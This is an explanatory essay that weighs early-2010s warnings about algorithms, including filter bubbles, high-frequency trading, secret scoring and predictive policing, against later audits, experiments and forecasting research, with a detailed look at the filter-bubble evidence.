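# Which early-2010s fears about algorithmic harm came true and which did not

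## What did critics fear algorithms would do between 2010 and 2015?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns information into an answer. Computers had run on algorithms for decades, but few people outside engineering had thought much about them. Between about 2010 and 2015, journalists, law professors, campaigners and public officials, mostly in the United States and Britain, began to warn about programs that rank, trade, score or decide with little or no human review of each case. In the debate that followed, "algorithm" usually meant a program of this kind.

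Some critics feared that personalised websites would cut people off from opinions they disliked. Others thought trading programs would destabilise the stock market or skim money from ordinary investors. A group of lawyers worried that secret scores would determine who got a loan or a job. By 2014 the White House was repeating several of these warnings in a report.

### What the programs did

In August 2012, Fortune magazine still had to explain to its readers how programs shaped an ordinary day. In its article *Rise of the bots* (Cendrowski, 2012), a Google program sorts the morning's email, another program promotes the busiest commenters on a sports gossip site, and Netflix suggests films after dinner based on its record of the customer's taste.

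A search engine finds far more pages than anyone will read, so a program ranks them. Social media feeds rank friends' posts for the same reason. Personalisation was newer, and made the order also depend on who was looking. In a New York Times article of May 2011, partly reprinted in Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser pointed out that two people searching Google for "Egypt" might get significantly different results because of their past clicks. Yahoo News and Google News already adjusted their home pages to each visitor. The month before his article, the same technology had begun to reach newspaper sites such as those of The Washington Post and The New York Times.

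Recommender systems predict what a user will want and offer it. Some rely on detailed descriptions of the goods. The company that became the music service Pandora, for example, paid hundreds of musicians to listen to songs and classify them by some 400 attributes, including rhythm and tonality. Netflix instead used the customer's own history. In the TED talk *How algorithms shape our world*, the entrepreneur Kevin Slavin (2011) said that Netflix's program determined 60 percent of the films people ended up renting, a figure he offered as a measure of how much one piece of software could affect a culture.

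Algorithms had advanced further in share trading. A fund selling a million shares uses a program to split the order into many small ones, because the price may drop before it finishes if the market learns of the sale. Other programs look for these small orders to infer what the seller is doing. Slavin asked his audience to picture the stock market as one crowd of algorithms trying to hide and another trying to find them. Some programs act as market-makers. They quote a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and earn the difference, called the bid-ask spread. Others watch several exchanges for differences in the price of the same share and trade on them before they disappear.

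High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading that depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, said its share of US equity turnover rose from less than a fifth in 2005 to between two-thirds and three-quarters by July 2011. *The race to zero* (Haldane, 2011) describes how exchanges had come to rent traders space for their servers beside the exchange's own machines, because every 100 miles of cable might add a thousandth of a second. A company called Spread Networks had dug an 825-mile trench between New York and Chicago to lay a faster cable.

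Scoring people was the oldest of these practices and the most regulated. *Big Data* (Executive Office of the President, 2014) describes how an American credit score is produced. An agency records whether a person pays bills on time, how many accounts they hold and for how long, and what they still owe. A statistical program compares that history with the repayment records of people with similar profiles and produces a number for how likely the person is to repay. Lenders use the number to decide whether to lend and on what terms. US law gives people the right to see and correct their file, and to learn when a lender has turned them down because of it. It also forbids the use of race, gender or religion in scoring.

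A second business had grown up around this regulated core. Firms called data brokers gather and sell information about people they have no dealings with. By 2014, they and others were selling dozens of other scores, which rated things like a person's suitability as a tenant, job security, influence over friends, and frailty. Companies produced many of these scores for marketing, which credit laws did not cover. Critics worried that someone would use them the way a bank uses a credit score, and that the person being scored would have no way to find out or object.

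### Why the alarm came when it did

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within the hour. About $1 trillion of market value vanished in half an hour, and more than a year later Haldane was still saying that nobody was sure why. This was the Flash Crash, and the term now covers any very fast, deep fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The crash was useful to writers on algorithms because it was dramatic and had no obvious culprit. Slavin built part of his talk on it, and the publisher of *Automate This* (Steiner, 2012) used it to promote the book. In August 2012, weeks before the book went on sale, the trading firm Knight Capital lost several hundred million dollars when its own programs malfunctioned.

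In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte imagined a "Daily Me", an online newspaper tailored to each reader's interests, which he saw as a good thing. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, describes Pariser's warning as nearly the same idea presented as a danger, and attributes the difference to a public mood that had soured since the early web. Pariser described Google, Facebook, Yahoo and Microsoft as racing to build personal filters, because the company with the most relevant results would get the most users and the most views for its advertisements. Personalisation requires information about each user, so the companies were also competing for personal data.

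"Big data" was a popular term for collections of records too large, too varied or too fast-moving for older methods of analysis. The Executive Office of the President cited estimates that the world created or copied about 1.8 zettabytes of information in 2011 and 4 zettabytes in 2013 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The cost of creating, capturing, managing and storing information had fallen to a sixth of its 2005 level. With storage that cheap and no way to know which records would turn out to be valuable, it made sense for companies to keep everything. Cheap computing also made it worthwhile to have programs do work that people used to do. In an example that Steiner's book takes from The New York Times, searching more than a million documents for a lawsuit cost $5 million with paralegals and $100,000 with a computer.

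### The warnings

The best-known fear came from Pariser (2011), who argued in *The Filter Bubble* that personalisation was isolating each of us with information that confirmed what we already believed.

Slavin's complaint was broader and less specific. He thought people had started to build systems whose behaviour they could not follow. His best example came from Amazon rather than Wall Street. An out-of-print book about flies was listed at $1.7 million, and a few hours later at $23.6 million plus shipping. Nobody was buying or selling; the pricing programs were reacting to each other in a loop, and no person was checking the prices. He also described a company that ran film scripts through software to predict their takings, and asked how anyone would know if programs like that went wrong. It is much less clear what a crash in culture would look like than a market crash, which shows up on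 a screen.

Christopher Steiner, a former Forbes reporter, set out to write about trading programs but also ended up covering medicine, music, dating and call centres. He expected software to spread through the professions, first imitating human judgement and then replacing it, and forecast that "jobs will disappear, lives will change, and industries will be reborn".

Haldane warned that fast traders supplied liquidity (the ease of buying or selling without moving the price) when markets were calm and withdrew it when they were turbulent. In his 2014 bestseller *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis accused high-frequency traders of rigging the US stock market by paying for faster connections, which let them see other people's orders coming and trade ahead of them.

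Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, criticized what he called "solutionism", the urge to treat every social problem as something software can fix. In March 2013 The Guardian ran *How Facebook Could Get You Arrested*, an extract on predictive policing from his book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. The Los Angeles police were using a program called PredPol, which drew on years of statistics on burglary and car theft to tell officers which small zones of the map to watch. Morozov objected that private companies would write the software and keep it secret, so outsiders could not check it for bias. Since crime tends to happen in poor and racially mixed areas, he argued, the program might give racial profiling a scientific excuse. He also warned that it would learn only from reported crimes. Many rapes and break-ins go unreported, and police who trusted the map might stop looking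 for them.

Morozov also worried about Facebook, which already scanned users' chats for signs of child abuse and could, he thought, easily look for other offences. He proposed regular independent audits of police algorithms rather than a ban on any of these practices. Regulators in Hong Kong and Australia had drafted similar rules for trading software after some trading disasters in August 2012. An auditor could inspect the code without the company having to publish it.

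Legal scholars were raising concerns before 2010. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that automated government systems were making rules and deciding individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards that American law requires for either. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) extended the argument to private scores for credit, work and housing, and called for a right to challenge them. Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* followed in January 2015, after the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) had described it as a forthcoming critique of the use of big data to analyse, predict and control behaviour.

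By then, government officials had raised concerns too. In January 2014, in a speech about reforming government surveillance, President Obama gave his counsellor John Podesta 90 days to review big data's effects on the country. Much of the resulting report, published on 1 May, deals with privacy, but more strikingly, it also warned of discrimination through "digital redlining". The term comes from the old practice in which banks drew lines around neighbourhoods, often black ones, where they would not lend. A program can do something similar without data on anyone's race if it uses their address.

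The evidence for this was thin but suggestive. The report cited Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for names more common among black Americans were likelier to bring up advertisements containing the word "arrest", though she could not determine why. It also cited retailers whose software gave bigger discounts to people in richer areas, perhaps only because those areas had more competing shops. Finally, it described Street Bump, a phone app Boston had built to detect potholes as people drove. Before the launch, its developers realised that the app would steer repairs towards wealthy streets, because poor and elderly residents were less likely to own smartphones. To avoid this, they gave it to the city's road inspectors first.

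The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also published a report on nine data brokers in May 2014. One broker held information on more than 1.4 billion transactions, and another added over 3 billion new data points to its files every month. The FTC (2014) found that brokers sorted people into marketing groups with names like "Urban Scramble", which had a high concentration of low-income Latinos and African Americans, and "Rural Everlasting", for single people over 66 with little education or money. The agency gave a mild example of how this might go wrong. A business could use a list of "Biker Enthusiasts" to offer motorcycle discounts, but an insurer could use the same list to infer that someone takes risks. The agency asked Congress for laws that would let people see their data, correct some of it and opt out.

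### Optimists and doubters

Many people at the time thought the critics were wrong or only half right. Steiner's *Automate This* appears among the warnings, but much of it is admiring. The View from the Blue House's *Review of Automate This* (2014) found that the book "largely celebrates" algorithms and the people who got rich from them. Cendrowski complained that Steiner said almost nothing about the dangers.

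Others doubted that algorithms had become so powerful. In *Taking stock of algorithms' power* (Los Angeles Times, 2012), Richard Waters of the Financial Times called the book's subtitle, *How Algorithms Came to Rule Our World*, premature. Many of the book's examples sounded to him like experiments, and he noted that people who had long followed artificial intelligence had learned to be very skeptical of predictions that machines would replace people. But he allowed that cheap computing and big data might make this time different.

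The two economists who write the blog Marginal Revolution disagreed about trading. In *More on High Frequency Trading and Liquidity* (2011), one of them recommended Haldane's speech and said his co-author was more optimistic about financial innovation than he was. Haldane himself reported some evidence for the optimists' view, citing studies in which fast trading had narrowed bid-ask spreads, which makes trading cheaper in normal times.

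Police departments also had figures on PredPol. Morozov, a critic of the software, reported that crime had fallen 13 percent in the five Los Angeles divisions using it, and burglaries by nearly 30 percent in Santa Cruz. These declines don't show what would have happened without the software. Morozov thought the trials were too recent to settle anything, but he called the early results impressive.

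Citron and Pasquale described and then disputed a moral argument for scoring. Its supporters said that human loan officers and employers have prejudices and bad days, whereas a program rates everyone in the same way. If the program made an odd inference from one purchase, they argued, the rest of a person's records should correct it. Citron and Pasquale answered that prejudice still gets in because people write the programs and supply the data, and that outsiders could not test the claim about self-correction while the methods stayed secret.

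The Executive Office of the President itself had mixed views. Its report credited data analysis with spotting early signs of infection in newborns that an experienced doctor would miss, and with stopping, preventing or identifying $115 million in fraudulent health payments in a program's first year. It also observed that hardly anyone used the tools for opting out of targeted advertising, perhaps because the tools were too hard to find or because most people did not mind the advertisements so long as the services were free.

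In *FTC Report on Data Brokers Fails to Address Consumer Privacy Concerns* (2014), the privacy group EPIC complained that the FTC had proposed only modest changes and had avoided the problem of scoring.

### The claims

Most of these warnings mixed description and prediction with general unease. The claims below are specific enough to compare with later evidence.

1. Personalised filters "control and limit the information that reaches our screens", and could leave people "sealed off in our own personalized online worlds". Pariser wrote this in the 2011 article that Who Built America? reprints.
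2. Personalisation affects "not just what you buy but how you think", and harms democracy by limiting citizens' contact with multiple viewpoints. This is from the same article.
3. Giving people what they think they want means "the same stuff, over and over again", as Pariser put it in a remark that The Marginalian (2011) printed.
4. "One piece of code with one idea about you" decides most of what people watch, and if such programs went awry nobody would know. This was Slavin in 2011.
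5. In the markets and elsewhere, "we're writing these things that we can no longer read". This too was Slavin, with the Flash Crash as his example.
6. "Flash Crashes, like car crashes, may be more severe the greater the velocity", and fast trading adds liquidity when there is plenty and removes it when it is scarce. FinanceFeeds' *This day in history* quotes this from the end of Haldane's 2011 speech.
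7. High-frequency traders have rigged the US stock market at the expense of ordinary investors. Lewis made this charge in 2014.
8. Predictive scores "harm individuals' life opportunities often in arbitrary and discriminatory ways", and they remain secret. Citron and Pasquale wrote this in 2014.
9. "Big data could enable new forms of discrimination and predatory practices", and could eclipse long-standing civil rights protections in housing, credit and employment. The Executive Office of the President gave this as a significant finding in 2014.
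10. If nobody can examine police algorithms, "we won't know what biases and discriminatory practices are built into them". This was Morozov in 2013.
11. Automated government systems make rules and decide people's cases at once, without the procedural safeguards of either. Citron argued this in 2008, and critics of the following years built on it.

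## How can an old warning be graded fairly?

Pariser warned that personalised filters could seal people off from each other. Two people may both have their facts right and still disagree about whether this came true, because they disagree about what would count. One can point out that Google does show different people different results, and the other can reply that most of the differences are small.

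Four questions resolve most of that disagreement. Did the predicted harm happen? Did it happen by the mechanism the critic described? Was it as big as the critic said? Did it happen by the date the critic gave or implied?

The mechanism matters a lot, though it is easy to overlook. If citizens read only their own side's news because they choose it themselves (researchers call this selective exposure), then Pariser was right about the result but wrong about the cause, and a law that stopped Google from personalising would fix nothing. Size matters because almost any warning is true to some tiny degree. The date is harder to judge because hardly any of the critics gave one. Many wrote in the present tense about things they thought were already under way, so it seems fair to give them until late 2026, more than eleven years after even the latest warning, and to note any harm that arrived much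 later than the wording suggested.

The answers lead to one of five verdicts:

- Borne out: the thing happened, at roughly the size and date in the warning and by roughly the mechanism.
- Partly borne out: it happened, but it was much smaller, came much later, had a different cause or affected only some of the people the warning was about.
- Not borne out: researchers looked in the right place, with methods that could have found the harm, and did not find it.
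- Averted: the harm would have happened, but the warning or a response to it prevented it, and there is evidence that the response worked.
- Unresolved: the evidence is too weak or too mixed to choose among the other four.

### Splitting up one warning

The warning that personalised search will trap citizens in their own politics contains at least four claims: that results differ from person to person, that they differ a lot, that each person therefore sees a narrower range of politics, and that this changes what people think. Each could be true while the next is false, and they need different kinds of evidence.

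Researchers use audits to find out whether and how much results differ, feeding a system chosen inputs and recording what comes out. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) reports an audit of Google with 200 users and of Bing with 100. On average, personalisation changed 11.7 percent of Google's results and 15.8 percent of Bing's, with wide variation by search term and position on the page. These averages don't separate political results from others, so a change in a list of restaurants counts as much as a change in a list of newspapers.

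Many auditors use "sock puppets", fake accounts run by a program. The auditor controls everything a puppet does, so it is easy to see which behaviour altered the output. But the findings may not hold for real people, according to *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024). A puppet that watches only partisan videos may well get partisan recommendations, but that doesn't show how many people watch that way. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) makes the stronger claim that without a comparison against real users, nobody can know whether an effect exists outside the artificial set-up.

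The same paper describes a problem with reading a program's code, which is what Morozov wanted auditors of police software to do. Programmers rarely write explicitly discriminatory rules, but a program can learn to discriminate from its data, so an auditor could read every line of code and miss it.

Testing whether people see a narrower range of politics requires records of what real people saw, and preferably of what they typed and clicked as well. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) used such records for 2018 and 2020. It found that differences in the partisan news Google showed people were small and inconsistent, and came partly from people searching for different things. However, strong Democrats and strong Republicans consistently chose to engage with more news from their own side than independents did. In 2018, strong Republicans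 also seemed to get more unreliable news from Google than independents did, but this result did not hold up after accounting for demographics and the wording of the searches.

Records like these are observational data, which researchers collect without intervening. They show real behaviour and can cover many years, but they are weak evidence about causes. If heavy viewers of partisan videos hold extreme views, the videos may have persuaded them, or they may have sought out videos that matched their existing views. Researchers can sometimes use an accident of timing to get better evidence of cause. For example, Facebook reached different American colleges at different times, so researchers could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. The comparison fails if the early colleges already differed from the others in some way that affects the outcome.

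A randomised experiment is the best way to find out whether a slanted selection changes anyone's opinion. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and used recommendations taken from it. Participants began with one video and then chose each next video from four suggestions, up to five videos in total. For some people, most of the suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. Participants were assigned to these groups at random, so a reliable difference in opinion between the groups afterwards would have to come from the suggestions.

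Three of the team's four experiments worked this way. In the fourth, participants watched fixed sequences, some of which grew more extreme. The experiments covered gun control and the minimum wage and had nearly 9,000 participants. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The experiments used videos rather than search results, so they do not settle the claim about Google. But they provide the right kind of evidence for a claim about changed opinions because they measured attitudes, which an audit of search results cannot do.

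### Why weeks do not settle years

Those viewing sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran much longer experiments. In one, described in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, people deactivated their accounts for six weeks. In another, described in Nyhan, Settle and colleagues' *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), the team showed users less content from sources that shared their politics, and the users felt no less hostile to the other side. This result does not rule out that social media polarises societies.

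*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) explains why that does not follow. One reason is that people affect each other. In an earlier Facebook experiment, a message let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A study that compared only individuals would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

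Another reason is that taking something away may not undo its effects. Long-time users of the language app Duolingo who stop for a week will still speak the language about as well as before, so a week-long test would miss what the app had taught them. Timing can also mislead. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and put on weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look beneficial.

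The groups in these experiments also influence each other. Researchers may switch someone to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. But that person's friends still have the algorithm and share what it shows them, so the switch only partly removes its influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most of these problems to push results towards zero, though they allow that some experiments may overestimate effects.

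The Duolingo and smoking analogies aren't evidence about Facebook in particular, but the same paper describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that fits the Duolingo one. Switching on the algorithmic feed affected people who had been using the chronological feed, while switching it off had no detectable effect on people who were used to it.

Researchers can reduce the leakage by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same condition. Social media companies have long done this when testing their own products, but the academic studies with Meta assigned people one at a time. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) acknowledges that outsiders who re-rank the feeds of individual volunteers cannot use this method.

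The experimenters know about these limits. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the economists behind the deactivation study, said in an article carried by Nordot that the experiment did not rule out a contribution to polarisation over longer periods. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger quotes a caveat from another Meta study that its design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning effects on a society once everyone has adjusted. He asks, with some exasperation, what we can learn from such a study.

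Null results from studies lasting weeks are good evidence against the fast version of the warning, in which a short time with a slanted feed changes a person's politics. They do not settle the slow version, in which a whole society changes over a decade, but they do not make it more likely either. If every null result is taken to show only that the real effect must be slower or more social, no evidence could ever count against the warning. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest looking for agreement between methods with different weaknesses, as climate scientists do, since neither a whole society nor the climate can be put through a randomised trial.

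### Harms that someone prevented

Sometimes a prediction fails because people listened to it and averted the harm. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse, and the city closes and repairs it, nobody should count the standing bridge against the engineer.

Anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the harm was prevented. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has been scoring experts' predictions since the 1980s. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two excuses that forecasters use when their predictions are in trouble, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. "We prevented it" can be used as an excuse in the same way. A harm should be graded as prevented only if there are signs that it was on its way, a record of what someone did about it, and a comparison, for instance between places that adopted the remedy and places that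 did not.

Liu and colleagues say it remains possible that earlier versions of YouTube's recommendation system radicalised people and that the company fixed the problem after criticism. This is plausible but has not been demonstrated. YouTube did update its algorithm in 2019, but the update alone doesn't prove that any harm was averted. The team's experiment offers a partial check, because it recreated some of the suspected danger by using recommendations more slanted than those of YouTube's current system. Opinions still barely moved. This is evidence against the idea that the old system radicalised people in a single sitting, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years of viewing.

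Boston's decision to give the Street Bump app to road inspectors first is a more promising case, though a small one. Inspectors drive all over the city, so this should have worked, but proving that it did would require a count of repairs by neighbourhood. Stock-market circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading, are another possible example.

### Vague words and stated odds

Pariser, Haldane and the White House report all hedged their warnings with "could" or "may", which don't specify a probability. *How Much Better Can We Get* (Tetlock, 2016) reports that "it could happen" covers probabilities from 2 to 56 percent, "it might happen" from 9 to 64, and "distinct possibility" from 21 to 84. A writer who says "could" can therefore claim credit if the event happens without having to admit error if it doesn't.

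Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), who worked with 888,328 geopolitical forecasts, observe that scholars, practitioners and pundits often prefer to leave their uncertainty vague. Tetlock (2015) explained in *Edge Master Class 2015* that scoring forecasts requires explicit probabilities and well-defined outcomes and time frames.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) if the event does not happen and 0.01 if it does. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.36 if the event does not happen and 0.16 if it does. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

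A related idea is calibration, the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* draws on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. He told Knowledge at Wharton that when the experts were 90 percent confident, they were right about 70 percent of the time. For those forecasts, the seven in ten that came true each get a penalty of 0.01 and the three in ten that didn't each get 0.81, for an average of 0.25. The experts would have averaged the same by saying 50 percent every time, and 0.21 by saying 70 percent.

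Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. Forecasts made with 60 percent confidence should be wrong four times in ten, so one miss proves very little. The critics of algorithms mostly made a few big claims each and gave no odds, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them or rank them against other technology forecasters. A grader can still assess the content of a warning, but should note the strength of its wording separately, because saying that something "could" happen is not a promise that it will, though the hedge shouldn't excuse everything.

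Tetlock also thinks the media favour overconfident experts. He said in the same interview that an expert who wants attention should be strident and claim to know more than he does. If Tetlock is right, the warnings people still remember from the early 2010s are probably bolder than the typical warning of the time.

### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone grading these warnings in 2026 knows much of what happened, and that knowledge distorts memory. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students in Israel to estimate how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union were, such as whether he would meet Mao at least once. They later asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates.

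About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they thought had not happened. For those, 57 percent remembered giving lower odds than they had, which is not far from chance. Many of Tetlock's experts also claimed to have given higher odds to what happened than they had, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

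This is hindsight bias, and later tests have mostly supported it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a catalogue entry on a related experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failures. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) reproduced the bias both when people recalled their own earlier estimates and when they imagined what they would have said without knowing the outcome.

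The bias can hurt critics, because a warning that came true looks obvious afterwards and readers may give its author too little credit. It can also help them, by making a vague warning seem much more precise once there is an event to match it to. The best protection is to start from the critic's original sentence and its date, and decide what it would have meant to a reader at the time before checking what happened.

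## Did personalisation shut people inside filter bubbles?

Pariser's book opens with two Google searches. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends to look up "BP". Both were educated, white, left-leaning women from the American Northeast. As Bruns quotes the story, one got news, including links about the spill, while the other got information for investors and nothing about the spill except an advertisement from BP.

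Pariser also said that during the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got reports of the protests and others got travel agencies. Goel (2013), in *Popping the Filter Bubble*, retells Pariser's story that posts from his conservative friends began to vanish from his Facebook feed. Pariser blamed the ranking program, which had learned from his clicks that he leaned left.

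### The argument and its forerunners

Pariser used these stories to argue that Google and Facebook put first whatever each person is most likely to click, because they record people's clicks and earn more when people click more. He reasoned that since people tend to click on what they already like and believe, unwelcome opinions move down the page and eventually disappear. In his account, everyone ends up in a "unique universe of information" and can't see what it leaves out, so people lose the sense of how unusual their view of the world is, and citizens who no longer share a set of facts have trouble governing themselves together.

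According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Pariser traced Google's filter bubble to 4 December 2009, when the company announced personalised search for everyone.

Negroponte had already imagined a newspaper with one reader, the "Daily Me". The political fear came from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned in a 2001 book that people would use the internet's vast choice to hear only from those who agreed with them, and that the resulting groups would drift apart. Sunstein originally described people doing this filtering themselves, and Pariser added that software now did it for them without asking.

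The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review from a research centre at Oxford, treats a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking programs produce without any active choice by the user. Pariser's case therefore holds only if ranking programs, rather than people's own choices, surround many people with like-minded voices.

### What Google showed people

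*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* found that personalisation altered 11.7 percent of Google's results. Its 200 volunteers all ran the same 80 searches, and each time two fresh accounts with almost no history ran the same search at the same moment. Even the fresh accounts sometimes got different results, because Google constantly tests changes on its users and its data centres are not always in sync. The researchers counted only differences beyond that background level as personalisation. Two friends comparing screens can't make this correction, so some of what Pariser noticed in 2010 may have been noise.

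The researchers read through the most personalised results and found that most of the differences came from location. Searches for Gap or Home Depot, for example, brought up nearby branches. This doesn't quite clear Google of creating filter bubbles, since "greece" and "human rights" were also among its ten most personalised searches, and politics was the most personalised category overall.

The team then built accounts whose whole history it controlled. For 30 days, some of them searched, clicked and browsed like people of a particular age, income or ethnic group, but they got almost the same results as accounts with no history. In a cruder test, the team assigned each of ten accounts one news site to favour. The Fox News account, for example, ran news searches 24 times a day and clicked on Fox News whenever it appeared on the first page. After a month, Google ranked the favoured sites no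 higher than before. Past searches affected results for only about ten minutes. Within that time, someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters would also see the chain's Hawaiian shops.

This result is a problem for Pariser, because the mechanism he described depended on learning from clicks. It also surprised the researchers, since Google had said in 2011 that it used people's search history. But they ran their tests in late 2012 and early 2013, so the results don't show what Google did in 2010. They also used only a month of artificial clicks, far less than the years of history Google holds on a real person.

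*You can't see what you can't see* (2019) describes one earlier study of academic searching that found a much larger difference, with only 53 percent of results appearing in both personalised and unpersonalised searches. That study got its unpersonalised results through Startpage and Tor, which hide who and where the searcher is. This removes the effect of location along with everything else, so the comparison can't show that the missing results had anything to do with the searcher's opinions.

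Fixed lists of searches also miss that people with different politics may type different words. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* addresses this by using a browser extension to save the pages people got from their own searches, including 227,659 pages from 459 Americans in 2020. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. In 2020 the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were 0.037 apart in the results Google showed them, 0.096 in the results they clicked, and 0.134 in all the news they visited online. The first gap is about the distance between The Washington Post and The New York Times, and the last is about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart, a site well to its right. All three gaps were wider in 2018, but in the same order.

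People who let researchers watch their browsing may not be typical, but Google showed opposing partisans more similar sources than they went on to choose for themselves.

Research in other settings had similar results. Bruns lists three studies from 2018, covering Google News in the United States and Google's news and search results in Germany. All three found that people with different interests saw largely the same sources. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found a mild effect in the opposite direction. It placed people on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how widely each news site's visitors were spread along it. The average variance was 3.59 among visitors who came through Google and 2.92 among those who came some other way.

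### What Facebook showed people

As the evidence on search came in, Pariser and others turned their attention to social media. Facebook was a more likely place to find filter bubbles because it selects what appears in the feed before users ask for anything, whereas people using a search engine at least type a question first.

Three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, published the main early study, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, in 2015. They tracked news stories over six months for 10.1 million American users who stated their politics in their profiles, recording what users' friends shared, what the ranking program showed users, and what users clicked. They gave each story a political score based on who shared it, and called it "cross-cutting" if it came mostly from the other side.

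| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if stories came from random users | about 45% | about 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of what friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Further reduction by Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction by the user's own clicks | 6% | 17% |

The reductions in the last two rows are relative to stories from the user's own side. On these figures, a liberal whose friends posted 24 opposing stories in every hundred would still have 22 or 23 in every hundred after Facebook ranked them. The ranking did remove some opposing stories, as Pariser predicted, but it came nowhere near shutting users off from them, and it made much less difference than their friends did.

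The paper concluded that people's choices limited what they saw more than algorithms did. This is plainly right for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking removed slightly more than their own clicking did. Pariser pointed to this in a reply carried by Gizmodo, arguing that an algorithm nearly as strong as people's own avoidance was "a pretty big deal". He was right about the comparison, but both effects were small. He seems to have partly accepted this, telling Communications of the ACM that the study was "good science" and that the bubble was smaller than he had expected.

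He also repeated a second worry from his book, that ranking would push down important public news in favour of lighter material. Data on the balance of left and right content can't test this, because a feed could be perfectly balanced between the parties and contain almost no politics.

Critics objected more to the sample. The Society Pages, a sociology site, pointed out that only 9 percent of users stated their politics, a figure given in the appendix but not in the paper. The researchers later put it at 25 percent of active American adults, in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), so the two figures presumably count different groups. Either way, the people studied were more active on the site than most users and probably more interested in politics. The researchers added that people in the sample with weaker views got more opposing material at every stage.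 If that holds for other Facebook users, the study overstates how narrow the typical feed was.

### Two readers who drift apart and see more of each other

Most people get news from several places, so a study of one site misses what they read elsewhere. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, used the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Articles that people reached through social networks and search engines were associated with a greater average political distance between readers, but also with more exposure to material from the side they liked less.

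Social media can widen the average distance between left- and right-leaning readers while showing each more articles from the other side. Suppose a left-leaning reader goes straight to her usual paper and reads ten articles, all scoring −0.2 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). On social media, she instead reads eight articles that score −0.6 and two that score 0.4, so her average moves from −0.2 to −0.4. If a right-leaning reader's scores mirror hers, the distance between their averages doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Yet each now reads two articles from the other side, where before they read none. Whether this counts as a filter bubble depends on whether the term means distance between people or never meeting the other side.

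Both effects were small in practice. Flaxman and colleagues found that people did the vast majority of their online news reading by going directly to the home pages of their favourite outlets, which were typically mainstream.

### Why the reviews seem to disagree

The Reuters Institute reviewed this research and found "no support for the filter bubble hypothesis". In most of the studies it covers, people who used search engines and social media got slightly more varied news than people who didn't. One reason is that the median person in Britain used just one online news source a week, so an algorithm that occasionally showed them a second one increased the variety. Another is that people who open Facebook to see family photographs also come across news they weren't looking for.

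Hartmann, Wang and colleagues seem to report the opposite in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024). Of the 129 studies they reviewed, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. They attribute most of the disagreement to what the researchers chose to measure.

A Conservative voter in Leeds might retweet only other Conservatives, but have Facebook friends who are relatives and old classmates of every political persuasion, and watch the BBC news most evenings. A typical network study would use only her Twitter data, group users by who retweets whom, place her in a cluster of Conservatives, and report an echo chamber. A survey of everything she reads and watches would find a fairly broad mix of political views. Both findings would be correct, but neither would test Pariser's claim about personalisation, because nobody has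 checked whether an algorithm chose any of what she saw.

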